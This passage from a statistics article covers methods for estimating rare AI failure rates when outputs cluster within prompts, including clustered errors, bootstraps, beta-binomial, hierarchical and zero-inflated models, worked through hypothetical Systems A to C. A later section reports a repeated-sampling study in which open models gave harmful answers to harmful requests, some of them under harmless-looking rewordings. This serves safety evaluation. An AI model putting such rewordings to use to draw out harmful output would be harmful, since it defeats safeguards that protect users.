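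Quasi-Poisson scaling assumes that the same φ applies to every prompt. This assumption is harmless when every prompt has 40 outputs, but doubtful when some have 10 and others 1,000, because the design effect grows with the number of outputs. The method also specifies only a mean and a variance, so an analyst can't use it to calculate the probability of a particular result, such as a prompt with no failures.

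Miller introduced clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, to language-model evaluation. Let *s*_ic be the result of output *i* in cluster *c* (1 for a failure, 0 for a benign output), s̄ the average over all *n* outputs, and SE the ordinary standard error. Then

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (*s*_ic − s̄)(*s*_jc − s̄).

The triple sum runs over pairs of outputs in the same cluster. When two outputs to a prompt both fail, their product is large and positive, which increases the standard error. For A, the ordinary variance is 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ and the pairs add 6.4 × 10⁻⁸, so the standard error is the square root of the total, 0.00031. If every prompt has the same number of outputs, an analyst can get practically the same answer by averaging each prompt's outputs and treating the 500 averages as the data.

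Miller's own clusters are groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 9.3, so the questions provided as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the correction is therefore hard to guess before running the test.

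Clustered errors need no assumption about how outputs within a cluster are related, but they do need many clusters that are independent of each other. Independence can fail if several prompts are variations on one theme. If A's prompts 1 and 2 were two wordings of the same request, they would belong in one cluster, and A's standard error would rise to 0.00041. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray address this by grouping prompts by their embeddings, which are numerical representations that place texts with similar meanings close together. Their Bayesian model reduced the mean absolute error of performance estimates by 4% to 73% on benchmarks of resistance to adversarial attacks.

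An evaluator can also put the effective sample size into one of the intervals for small counts. A's twelve failures in 20,000 outputs become 3.8 failures in 6,350, and the exact formula then gives 0.00016 to 0.0016. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a similar problem in which several people each wrote multiple texts. The intervals were accurate only when they used both the corrected sample size and the right degrees of freedom, which measure how much independent information the variance estimate is based on. A's variance estimate has very few degrees of freedom.

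### Resampling whole prompts

The cluster bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by resampling prompts, without a formula for the variance. A computer draws 500 prompts at random from A's 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all 40 of a prompt's outputs each time that prompt is drawn. It then calculates the failure rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. For A, this interval is about 0.0001 to 0.0013.

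The main weakness is that resamples can contain only prompts from the original test. A resample can include prompt 1 three times, but it can't include a prompt that fails on half of its outputs, because the test had none. At the low end, about one resample in 400 contains none of the six failing prompts and gives a rate of zero. With so few failing prompts, both limits depend on which ones the test happened to include.

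The estimated uncertainty depends heavily on what the computer resamples. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which deals with AI agents that operate software, reports that resampling only the repeated attempts at each task greatly understates the uncertainty. The same happens with A, where keeping all 500 prompts and resampling only the outputs within each one gives a standard error of 0.00017, about half the clustered figure. That would be correct for a claim about these 500 prompts alone, but it is too small for a claim about future use.

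The paper recommends a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples at every level of the data. The paper's levels are scenarios, then environment configurations, then attempts. For A, resampling prompts and then outputs within them gives a standard error of 0.00035, compared with 0.00031 from the cluster bootstrap. The hierarchical estimate is larger because the variation between A's prompt counts already includes the randomness of the outputs, and the second stage adds it again. This double counting is worst when each cluster is small. Anglin found the hierarchical bootstrap much too conservative when each person had written only a few texts, but more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when each had written a moderate number.

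### Models in which the failure probability varies

An analyst can also model the clustering directly. The beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt has its own failure probability *p*ᵢ, drawn from a beta distribution, and that its outputs are independent once *p*ᵢ is fixed:

*p*ᵢ ~ Beta(α, β), *y*ᵢ ~ Binomial(*K*, *p*ᵢ).

The overall failure rate is α/(α + β), and the within-prompt correlation ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). The variance of a count is the binomial variance times 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ, the same design effect as before. Matching A's mean and variance gives α ≈ 0.010 and β ≈ 17.1. Because α is so small, nearly all prompts have failure probabilities close to zero, while a few have much higher ones.

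This fits A's data rather well. With these parameters, about 6.3 of the 500 prompts should fail at least once, and six did. If every prompt had the same failure probability of 0.0006, the expected number would be about 11.9.

The negative binomial model does the same for the Poisson distribution. Each prompt has its own expected count, drawn from a gamma distribution, and the variance of a count with mean μ is

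μ + μ²/*k*.

A small *k* means strong overdispersion, and the negative binomial approaches the Poisson as *k* grows. For A, *k* is about 0.011, and the expected number of failing prompts is 6.4, almost the same as before. The negative binomial is the natural choice when exposure is measured in hours or miles, or differs between units. It has no upper limit on the count, so it suits prompts that fail nearly every time less well than the beta-binomial, which allows at most 40 failures in 40 outputs.

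Both models assume that a single smooth curve describes all prompts. If some prompts cannot fail, or if a few fail for a different reason from the rest, the fitted curve may be wrong in the tail even when it matches the mean and variance. Models for extra zeros account for the prompts that cannot fail.

| 95% interval for A | Failures per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| Exact, outputs treated as independent | 31 to 105 |
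| Normal, clustered standard error | 0 to 120 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 10 to 130 |
| Exact, effective sample size | 16 to 157 |
| Quasi-Poisson, logarithmic scale | 22 to 164 |
| Beta-binomial likelihood | 21 to 200 |

The interval in the last row contains every failure rate at which a beta-binomial model, with the dispersion that best suits that rate, fits the data nearly as well as the overall best fit. Its upper limit is the highest because it allows for uncertainty about the clustering as well as about the rate. The bootstrap can only resample the prompts in the test, and the other methods estimate the clustering once and treat that estimate as exact. For a safety claim, where the upper limit matters most, the beta-binomial figure seems the most defensible of the six.

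The evidence that real AI results are overdispersed comes mostly from tests of ability. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, gave ten small or inexpensive language models source code containing 95 publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities. Each model searched for each vulnerability four times in each of two set-ups, which makes 7,600 runs. The team then fitted several statistical models to the number of detections in each set of four. In the simplest, the log-odds of detection depend on the strength of the scanner minus the difficulty of the vulnerability. (Log-odds, written logit *p*, are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).)

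The comparison used expected log predictive density, the sum of the log probabilities that a model gives to results it was not fitted to. The beta-binomial version of the simplest model scored 155 points higher than the binomial version, with a standard error of about 21. In a more flexible model with an extra parameter for each vulnerability, the advantage was about 105 points. Averaged over the 1,900 sets of four runs, 155 points means that the beta-binomial version gave a typical unseen count about 8% more probability.

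The paper concludes that repeated runs are more correlated than binomial sampling would produce. A likely reason is that some models are unusually good or bad at particular vulnerabilities, which the difference between a model's strength and a vulnerability's difficulty cannot capture. One sentence in the paper reverses the effect of the dispersion parameter, κ. Under the paper's formula, the correlation is 1/(κ + 1), so repeated runs are more correlated when κ is smaller.

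*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports a similar result on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The beta-binomial extension fitted much better on both. It barely changed the ranking of the agents, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Buran and Čadek also worked on HoF-Bench, which comes from AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability scanners, so this isn't independent confirmation. All of these tests also measure fairly common successes. The best model in HoF-Bench found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities, whereas System A fails on one output in 1,700. The results are good evidence that repeated runs are rarely independent trials with a common probability, but evaluators can't apply their figures to a rare failure.

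### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model extends the same idea to several levels. A typical one for A would be

*y*ᵢ ~ Binomial(40, *p*ᵢ), logit(*p*ᵢ) = μ + *u*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²),

with prior distributions on μ and σ. Further terms can represent the topic of a prompt, the language or the version of the system. Agent tests often have several such levels. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses scenarios, instances of each scenario and repeated samples of each instance, and notes that averaging pass rates up these levels is easy, while carrying the uncertainty along takes more care.

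The main advantage is partial pooling, which means each prompt's estimate also uses the results for all the others. In the beta-binomial fit to A, the pooled estimate for a prompt with *y* failures in 40 outputs is (α + *y*)/(α + β + 40). For prompt 1, that is 8.8% instead of the observed 12.5%. Each of the 494 prompts without a failure gets about 0.018% instead of zero, and together they account for about 30% of A's estimated failure rate.

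*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind, with free software. The team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Their most relevant example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents. They ran four language models on it, some at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten attempts per task in each setting, for a total of 11,650 results. On most tasks, a model passed all its attempts or failed them all. A beta-binomial model with separate terms for language model, difficulty, reasoning effort and task fit these results better than a binomial model with the same terms, as measured by an information criterion that estimates accuracy on new data. The team recommends beta-binomial models for agent evaluations in general.

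Part of that advantage may come from the priors. The binomial model also had a term for each task, but its prior kept the differences between tasks small on the log-odds scale, and it used the same terms for every language model. So it could hardly represent a task that one language model always passes and another always fails.

Priors are a more serious problem for rare failures. HiBayES typically gives the overall log-odds a Normal(0, 1) prior, which centres the success rate on 50%. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the log-odds of A's failure rate are about −7.4, more than seven standard deviations from the centre. In a simple binomial model, this prior would raise the estimate for A from 0.0006 to about 0.00095. For C, which had no failures in 20,000 outputs, the estimate would be about 0.0004, more than twice the rule-of-three upper bound. An evaluator who uses the software for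 rare failures needs to move the centre of the prior and check how much the estimate depends on the prior.

In a model on the log-odds scale, the overall failure rate is the average of *p*ᵢ over the whole distribution of *u*ᵢ. Converting μ into a probability gives the failure rate of a typical prompt instead, which is lower because the average includes the worst prompts. Matching the model to A's mean and variance gives a σ of about 2.1, and the typical prompt's rate is then only about a tenth of the overall rate.

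Researchers disagree about how much hierarchical models change the width of an interval. Luettgau and colleagues report that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than their model's 95% intervals, but one standard error on either side covers only about 68%. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.47 on 1,257 coding problems and 0.84 on 6,768 reasoning questions. Ordinary 95% intervals would be 0.44 to 0.50 and 0.83 to 0.85, nearly identical to the hierarchical model's 0.44 to 0.49 and 0.83 to 0.85. That example uses one answer per question, so it has no repeated outputs to correct for. NIST fitted similar models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that they gave narrower intervals than simple averages did when estimating performance on the wider population of questions. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the data, some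 of which an analyst can check.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compared ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. The methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates, which can make two models look different when they are not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

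That is an argument for hierarchical models when data are scarce, but a strong prior makes even a wrong estimate stable, as the example of C shows. For a single failure rate like A's, with one level of clustering, a beta-binomial model provides most of the same benefit with fewer assumptions. A hierarchical model is more useful when the test covers several topics or systems and the evaluator wants a rate for each.

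### How little six failing prompts reveal

Every correction so far depends on an estimate of the clustering, and for A that estimate is based on six prompts. Prompt 1 contributes 66% of the sum of squares used to compute the variance, and prompt 2 another 23%. Without prompt 1, A's design effect would fall from 3.15 to 1.85.

A beta-binomial likelihood gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 13 for the design effect, so A's effective sample size could be anything from about 1,500 to 12,500 outputs. The figure of 6,350 is only the best guess, and reporting it without a range would overstate its precision.

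The degrees of freedom show this too. With 500 prompts, the textbook value is 499, which gives a multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval. Using 499 would be right if the counts followed a bell curve. A common approximation that accounts for how unevenly the failures are spread gives A only about four degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier to about 2.75. The half-width of A's interval would then be about 0.00084 instead of 0.0006.

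System B's data are even less informative. Its four failures fell on three prompts, two of them on prompt 1, which gives a design effect of 1.5. If one of those two had fallen on a prompt with no other failures, the design effect would have been 1.0, indicating no clustering. If four failures were scattered at random over 20,000 outputs, two or more would fall on the same prompt only about 1.2% of the time, so B's failures probably do cluster, but there are too few of them to tell how strongly.

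The most dangerous estimation errors come from prompts that are not in the sample. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 in the reference distribution fails half the time. Such prompts would add 0.00025 to the failure rate, over 40% of A's observed rate, but a random sample of 500 prompts would include none of them about 78% of the time. If A's test had included just one in place of a benign prompt, with 20 failures in its 40 outputs, the observed rate would have been 0.0016 and the design effect about 13.7. A test that misses these prompts underestimates both the failure rate and the standard error, so the interval is too narrow in just those tests where the estimate is too low. Solving this problem requires more prompts or a method that searches for the bad ones, because widening the interval by a fixed factor does not correct it.

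### The bound for System C

None of the corrections work for System C, which had no failures. The variance and the mean are both zero, so φ̂ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The clustered standard error and the width of the bootstrap interval are also zero. C's results are equally consistent with failures spread evenly over all prompts and with failures concentrated on a few bad prompts that the test missed.

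An evaluator can still find limits for the bound. The 500 prompts are an independent random sample, so the rule of three applies to them whatever happens within each prompt. Let *q* be the probability that a random prompt produces at least one failure in 40 outputs. No prompt did, so the 95% upper bound on *q* is 3/500 = 0.006. If prompts that fail at all produce *c* failures in 40 outputs on average, the failure rate per output is

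*q* × *c*/40.

The evaluator does not know *c*, but *c* must lie between 1 and 40. If failing prompts almost never fail twice, the bound is 0.006/40 = 3/20,000 = 0.00015, the same as the rule of three gives for 20,000 outputs. If they fail every time, the bound is 3/500 = 0.006, which is 40 times as high. At a million outputs a day, the first bound allows up to 150 failures a day and the second up to 6,000.

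Narrowing this range requires evidence from outside C's test. A's failing prompts produced two failures each on average, and if C's were similar, its bound would be 0.0003. This is less than 3.15 times the original bound because the chance of a clean test depends on how many prompts fail at least once, whereas the design effect gives extra weight to prompts that fail many times. But if C's developer trained it to avoid most failures, the training may have fixed the prompts that failed occasionally and left a few that fail reliably, in which case A would be a poor guide to C.

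Anglin's fix for zero counts has the same difficulty. For independent data, she proposes adding one invented success and one invented failure before bootstrapping, so that the interval no longer collapses to a point. When failures cluster, the upper limit depends on what is added, and that choice is an assumption about clustering. For C, adding a single failed output gives an upper limit of about 0.00015, while adding a whole prompt that fails 40 times gives about 0.006.

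Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing each randomly drawn prompt only once. If C had answered 20,000 different prompts this way without a failure, its bound would be 0.00015, however strongly its failures cluster within prompts.

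## Models for extra zeros

The beta-binomial and negative binomial models give every prompt a nonzero chance of failing. A zero-inflated model adds a second group of prompts that cannot fail. Zeros from this group are called structural zeros, and zeros from prompts that could have failed but did not in the test are called sampling zeros. A statistics tutorial from UCLA illustrates the difference with 250 groups of visitors to a state park, who reported how many fish they had caught. Some groups reported zero because they never fished and others because they fished but caught nothing, and nobody recorded which groups had fished.

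The distinction matters for AI systems because only the prompts behind sampling zeros will produce failures as use grows. An evaluator can sometimes identify structural zeros directly. For example, an agent cannot delete a production database during a task that gives it no access to one. If the logs record access, the evaluator can estimate the failure rate on tasks with access and multiply it by those tasks' share of all tasks. The models below are for cases where nobody knows which zeros are structural.

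### Zero-inflated and hurdle models

Let *f*(*y*) be an ordinary count distribution, such as the Poisson. In a zero-inflated model, a unit is a structural zero with probability π, and otherwise its count follows *f*:

P(*Y* = 0) = π + (1 − π)*f*(0),

P(*Y* = *y*) = (1 − π)*f*(*y*) for *y* > 0.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown parameters. For the zero-inflated Poisson model, in which the units that can fail have a mean count of μ, it is

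*L*(π, μ) = ∏_(*y*ᵢ=0) [π + (1 − π)e^(−μ)] × ∏_(*y*ᵢ>0) (1 − π) e^(−μ) μ^(*y*ᵢ)/*y*ᵢ!.

The overall mean is (1 − π)μ, and the variance is the mean times (1 + πμ), so structural zeros alone cause overdispersion. A zero-inflated negative binomial model also allows the failure rate to vary among the units that can fail.

A hurdle model makes no distinction between kinds of zero. One part gives the probability *p*₀ that a count is zero, and the other describes the positive counts:

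*L*(*p*₀, μ) = ∏_(*y*ᵢ=0) *p*₀ × ∏_(*y*ᵢ>0) (1 − *p*₀) [e^(−μ) μ^(*y*ᵢ)/*y*ᵢ!]/(1 − e^(−μ)).

Once zeros are excluded from the Poisson distribution, dividing the probabilities of the positive counts by 1 − e^(−μ) makes them add up to one. *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data* (Feng, 2021) gives the example of health care, where one process determines whether a person seeks care and another determines how often. A chatbot might behave similarly if its first harmful answer in a conversation made further ones more likely.

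The two models often fit equally well. For System A, the hurdle estimate of *p*₀ is 494/500 = 0.988. The six failing prompts had two failures each on average, which corresponds to μ ≈ 1.59 once the zeros are removed. Feng shows how to convert a hurdle model into a zero-inflated one by equating their probabilities of a zero:

π = (*p*₀ − *f*(0))/(1 − *f*(0)) = (0.988 − 0.203)/0.797 ≈ 0.985.

The likelihood is the same, but the interpretation is different. According to the zero-inflated model, about 7.5 of the 500 prompts can fail. Six of them did, and the other 1.5 are sampling zeros among the 494 benign prompts. The model does not identify which ones, because it gives every benign prompt the same 99.7% probability of being a structural zero.

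The conversion fails when there are fewer zeros than the count distribution predicts, because π would have to be negative. This can happen in one part of a data set even when the whole set has more zeros than predicted. In one of Feng's set-ups, half the units belong to a group in which 27% of counts are zero, although the count distribution alone would give 73%. A hurdle model can represent that group, unlike a zero-inflated model. Feng simulated 200 data sets for each combination of settings, with 300 to 700 observations each, and found that the hurdle model fitted better as such groups grew larger. Without them, the two models fitted almost equally well. When Feng generated the data from a zero-inflated model with a single yes-or-no predictor, the hurdle model fitted just as well, so we cannot tell from a good fit which process produced the zeros.

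A hurdle parameter *p*₀ estimated from 40 outputs per prompt provides no basis for predicting how many prompts would have zero failures in 400 outputs. A zero-inflated model can predict this, because π stays fixed while μ grows in proportion to the number of outputs.

### How many zeros are too many

A large share of zeros does not by itself justify using either model. *Statistical modeling of patterns in annual reproductive rates* (2019), an ecology paper, notes that a distribution without zero inflation can still contain many zeros if its mean is low. A's mean is only 0.024 failures per prompt. The tutorial *lots of zeros* (2019) describes a useful check, which compares the number of zeros the fitted model predicts with the number in the data.

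With a mean of 0.024 failures per prompt, a Poisson model predicts 500 × e^(−0.024) ≈ 488 prompts without a failure, but the test had 494. The six extra zeros come from the clustering of A's failures. The negative binomial model from the previous section already accounts for this clustering and predicts about 493.6 zeros, without assuming that some prompts can never produce a failure.

The zero-inflated Poisson model, fitted by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the data most probable), predicts exactly 494 zeros. With no predictors, the model has a free parameter for the zeros, so it will reproduce their number exactly in any data set that has more of them than a Poisson model predicts. The exact match is therefore not evidence that structural zeros exist.

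| Model for System A | Prompts that cannot fail | Expected zeros in 500 prompts | Log-likelihood | Prompts with a failure in 10,000 outputs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0% | 488.1 | −63.3 | 99.8% |
| Negative binomial | 0% | 493.6 | −40.6 | 7% |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial, *k* fixed at 1 | 97.6% | 494.0 | −40.8 | 2.4% |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 98.5% | 494.0 | −41.7 | 1.5% |

The log-likelihoods rule out the Poisson model but barely distinguish the other three. A's data are about three times as probable under the negative binomial as under the zero-inflated Poisson, which is weak evidence. A more serious problem is that the model in the third row, in which 97.6% of prompts can never fail, fits almost as well as a model in which every prompt can fail. With six failing prompts, the analyst cannot tell whether the number of prompts that can never fail is zero or nearly 500.

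*Estimating marginal effects with zero-inflated models* (Li, Kwok and Lawrence, 2026) uses the Vuong test, a significance test that compares how well two models fit each observation, to justify a zero-inflated model for survey data. According to UCLA's tutorial, statisticians no longer consider the test valid for this purpose. The ordinary negative binomial is the zero-inflated version with π = 0, and the test's usual bell-curve approximation does not hold for two models related in this way. Choosing a model by any such test also adds uncertainty, which the final interval leaves out if the analyst computes it as though the model had been known in advance.

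UCLA also advises against using zero-inflated negative binomial models on small samples, though it notes that the literature doesn't clearly define small. In the fishing example, resampling the 250 groups gave standard errors for the zero part of the model about twice as large as the model-based ones. A has more than 250 prompts, but only six with any failures. If all six were about one topic, a zero part with a term for topic would have no finite best estimate, because the fit would keep improving as π for the other topics approached one.

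System C's data are even less informative about π and μ. The likelihood of 500 zeros is [π + (1 − π)e^(−μ)]^500, which reaches its maximum of one whenever π = 1 or μ = 0. The data are therefore equally consistent with every prompt being incapable of failing and with every prompt having a negligible failure rate. The earlier bound of 0.6% on the share of prompts that fail within 40 outputs still holds, but estimating π and μ separately requires information from outside the test.

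### What more outputs would show

The choice of model matters even when the models give similar results for the test, as the last column of the table shows. All four give A an overall failure rate of 0.0006. But with 10,000 outputs per prompt instead of 40, the negative binomial predicts at least one failure on about 7% of prompts, while the zero-inflated Poisson predicts 1.5%. With even more outputs, the zero-inflated figure would stay at 1.5%, because every prompt that can fail would already have failed. The negative binomial figure would keep rising, to about 18% after a billion outputs per prompt.

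An evaluator can test these predictions with far fewer than 10,000 outputs per prompt. If A answered every prompt another 360 times, about 11 of the 494 benign prompts should fail for the first time under the negative binomial, but only one or two under the zero-inflated Poisson. These 180,000 new outputs would distinguish the models far better than any further analysis of the original 20,000.

The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues is a larger test of this kind on real models. Llama-3.1-8B and four other openly available models answered the same 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response, both for a single greedy response (generated by always choosing the most likely next word) and for 10,000 randomly sampled responses.

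| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in how the models chose their words and in how many responses they gave, and a prompt with a harmless greedy response may still fail often under random sampling. A smaller run allows a fairer comparison. Angell and colleagues drew 100 random responses to each of 100 of the requests, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 11% of those requests harmfully at least once. Allowing for the different set of requests, the increase from 11% to 74% is mostly due to drawing more responses, so many of the zeros after 100 responses were sampling zeros.

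Repetition also changed the ranking. After 100 responses per request, Qwen2.5-7B had answered 17% of the requests harmfully at least once, compared with 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. After 10,000, Llama's percentage was ten points higher than Qwen's, and the paper reports that the order changed after about 1,000. Qwen seems to have had more requests with a fairly high failure probability, and Llama more with a very low one. Which model has fewer dangerous prompts therefore depends on how often users send each one. These percentages don't show which model has the higher average failure rate.

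Grader error is a possible alternative explanation, since Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge model is fallible. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear to fail at least once. But only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's requests had any flagged response, which implies at most about one false alarm in 50,000 responses. At that rate, false alarms alone would make roughly 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's requests appear to fail, far below 74%. This assumes that the judge makes similar errors on both models' responses.

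The experiment is strong evidence against treating a harmful request that has produced only refusals as a structural zero. Angell and colleagues argue that existing evaluations implicitly do this by dividing inputs into those that elicit harmful outputs and those that do not. When a language model samples from its full set of candidate words, each candidate has a positive probability, so almost any failure is possible in principle. A developer can create true zeros by adding a filter or removing unlikely candidates, but only for failures that the restriction rules out completely.

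Some failure probabilities are so small that they are practically the same as structural zeros. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one particular request about five times in a trillion. No feasible number of repeated trials could distinguish that rate from zero. But the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings of the request raised the estimate to 0.0015. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero for the original wording and 0.14 for the worst rewording. A prompt that is effectively a structural zero may therefore have similar wordings that fail quite often, and users are likely to send some of them.

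The wide spread of these probabilities also counts against the zero-inflated Poisson model, which assigns the same failure rate to every prompt that can fail. A zero-inflated negative binomial avoids that assumption. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary traffic, because all 313 requests were harmful. The paper notes that a typical safe prompt has a negligible chance of producing some of the failures it studied, so a random sample of real prompts could well consist mostly of near-structural zeros, plus a small group of prompts whose failure probabilities vary widely.

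### Testing for a difference when most counts are zero

When evaluators test whether a change to a system has affected its failures, their choice of statistical model influences how often they detect a real effect and how often they report one that doesn't exist. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) measured both in *A Simulation Study of the Performance of Statistical Models for Count Outcomes*, using artificial data resembling trials of programs to reduce drinking. Some participants never drink and the rest drink varying amounts, so a program can increase the number of abstainers, reduce how much the others drink, or do both.

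The team generated data from a zero-inflated Poisson model with 100 to 500 participants and 20% to 80% zeros. For each combination of settings, they created 1,000 data sets and applied five kinds of model: Poisson, negative binomial, zero-inflated Poisson, marginalized zero-inflated Poisson, and ordinary linear regression. They ran the linear regression on the raw counts and again on the logarithm of each count plus one. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level should report one in about 5% of data sets.

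The Poisson model reported false effects more often than that in every setting, and the problem worsened as the share of zeros increased. Its standard errors are too small for overdispersed data. In an earlier simulation study, *A cautionary note regarding count models of alcohol consumption*, the Poisson model reported a false effect in 47% of data sets when the variance was 8 times the mean, and in 58% when it was 14 times the mean. A's design effect of 3.15 would give a false-positive rate of about 27% if the estimates roughly followed a bell curve.

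The negative binomial instead became too conservative when zeros were common. Its false-positive rate was close to 5% with up to 30% zeros, but with 40% or more it fell below that, and the model missed more real effects. The zero-inflated Poisson controlled false positives well when testing the amount of drinking. It was the most powerful method when the program affected only the part of the model being tested, but it lost power when the program changed both parts in the same direction, because each of its tests uses only one part of the effect. The marginalized version, which tests the overall mean, generally did best in that case.

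Linear regression on the raw counts was almost as powerful as the marginalized model and kept its false-positive rate near 5%. It ignores both the zeros and the skewed distribution of the counts, but with one yes-or-no treatment it largely compares average counts between two groups, and averages over a few hundred people are roughly normally distributed. Taking logarithms of the counts generally reduced its power. *Assessment and Selection of Competing Models for Zero-Inflated Microbiome Data* also found that linear regression controlled false positives and had good power when both effects pointed the same way. It was much less reliable when the effects opposed each other or only one was present. That is a weakness if the analyst wants to detect any change at all. If the question is about the overall rate, there is no change to detect when the two effects cancel out.

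These results transfer only partly to rare failures. Zhou and colleagues simulated their data from the same family of models that performed best, and gave every participant who drinks nearly the same average. With 500 participants and 80% zeros, there are still 100 positive counts, whereas A has six in 500. A comparison of averages is less reliable when so few counts are positive and two prompts supply eight of the twelve failures. The negative binomial's poor performance depends on the shape of the simulated data as well as the share of zeros, since that model fits A's 98.8% zeros well. Even in the simulations, statistical power was often low. With 100 participants, no method reached 80% power when the program had both effects, and an effect on the number of abstainers alone was hard to detect even with 500.

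### Coefficients and the overall failure rate

A zero-inflated regression has two equations. If *x* is 1 for a retrained system and 0 for the original, they are

logit π = γ₀ + γ₁*x* and log μ = β₀ + β₁*x*.

The coefficient β₁ compares failure rates only among prompts that can fail, and γ₁ compares the odds that a prompt cannot fail. Neither alone measures the effect on the overall failure rate, which depends on the product (1 − π)μ. Suppose retraining reduced the share of A's prompts that can fail from 1.5% to 0.5%, but the prompts that still could fail averaged 3.2 failures in 40 outputs instead of 1.59. The factor e^(β₁) would be about 2, which could suggest that the system had become twice as bad, even though its overall failure rate would have fallen by a third, from 0.0006 to 0.0004.

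The ratio of the new overall mean to the old one is

e^(β₁) × (1 + e^(γ₀))/(1 + e^(γ₀ + γ₁)).

If the zero equation also includes other predictors, such as a prompt's topic, their terms enter both exponents in the fraction, so the ratio varies by topic. Suppose retraining triples the odds that a prompt cannot fail and leaves μ unchanged. The failure rate then falls by about two thirds on a topic where 98.5% of prompts could not fail before retraining, but by only half on a topic where 50% could not. To state one overall effect, the analyst must average the predicted rates over the reference distribution, then calculate the uncertainty of the result.

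Marginalized models avoid this extra step by writing an equation for the overall mean ν itself:

log ν = α₀ + α₁*x*.

The equation for π stays the same, and the mean among prompts that can fail is μ = ν/(1 − π). The analyst substitutes this into the zero-inflated likelihood and estimates α and γ together. Then e^(α₁) is the ratio of overall failure rates, which is two thirds in the retraining example. This ratio applies to every topic if the model has no interaction between topic and retraining. Li and colleagues provide free software for the Poisson and negative binomial versions.

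They argue that the marginalized model's main result no longer depends on the untestable assumption about where the zeros come from. This seems too strong because, as they also say, the marginalized model makes the same assumption about how the data arise, and its likelihood has the same form. The analyst can, however, interpret α₁ without deciding which prompts are structural zeros. The estimate and its standard error can still be wrong if the assumed distribution is wrong, although the software offers robust standard errors that partly protect against this.

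*Marginalized mixture models for count data from multiple source populations* drops the assumption that some units cannot fail. It combines two count distributions, each with its own mean, and again models the overall mean directly. For a language model, one distribution could describe the many prompts that almost never fail and the other the few that fail often. This fits the repeated-sampling results better than assuming that some prompts have a failure probability of exactly zero. But it adds a failure rate that must be estimated from prompts with few or no failures, so it would need far more data than A's six failing prompts provide.

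## Count models compared with flexible learners

The models so far describe how failures are spread across prompts without using any information about the prompts. An evaluator often knows each prompt's topic, language and length, and might use these to explain why some prompts fail more often than others. Whether this helps depends on the task.

Estimating A's overall failure rate requires only a random sample and a count. A predictor trained on the same twelve failures adds little, although prediction-powered inference can use predictions for many ungraded outputs to make an estimate from a smaller graded sample more precise. Explaining how the rate varies with known factors requires a regression whose coefficients have a clear meaning. Flexible learners, such as boosted trees and neural networks, learn from data how inputs relate to failure. They may do better when the aim is to predict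 which new inputs will fail, because only accuracy matters then.

A model can rank prompts well by their risk of failure and still estimate the overall failure rate badly. For example, a model that predicts twice the true failure probability for every prompt ranks the prompts perfectly but doubles the overall rate.

### Count regression and rate ratios

In a Poisson regression, the expected number of failures μᵢ on unit *i* depends on its exposure *E*ᵢ and its known characteristics:

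log μᵢ = log *E*ᵢ + β₀ + β₁*x*ᵢ.

Statisticians call log *E*ᵢ the offset. Its coefficient is fixed at one, so doubling the number of outputs doubles the expected number of failures. Raising *x* by one while any other predictors stay the same multiplies the failure rate by e^(β₁), the rate ratio.

Suppose that 100 of A's 500 prompts are requests for medical advice, including prompts 1 to 4. The medical prompts then have 10 failures in 4,000 outputs, a rate of 0.0025, while the others have 2 in 16,000, a rate of 0.000125. The rate ratio is 20, with an ordinary 95% interval of 4.4 to 91. Allowing for clustering within prompts widens the interval to about 3 to 120. Even the wider interval is too narrow if the evaluator picked the medical topic after seeing which prompts failed.

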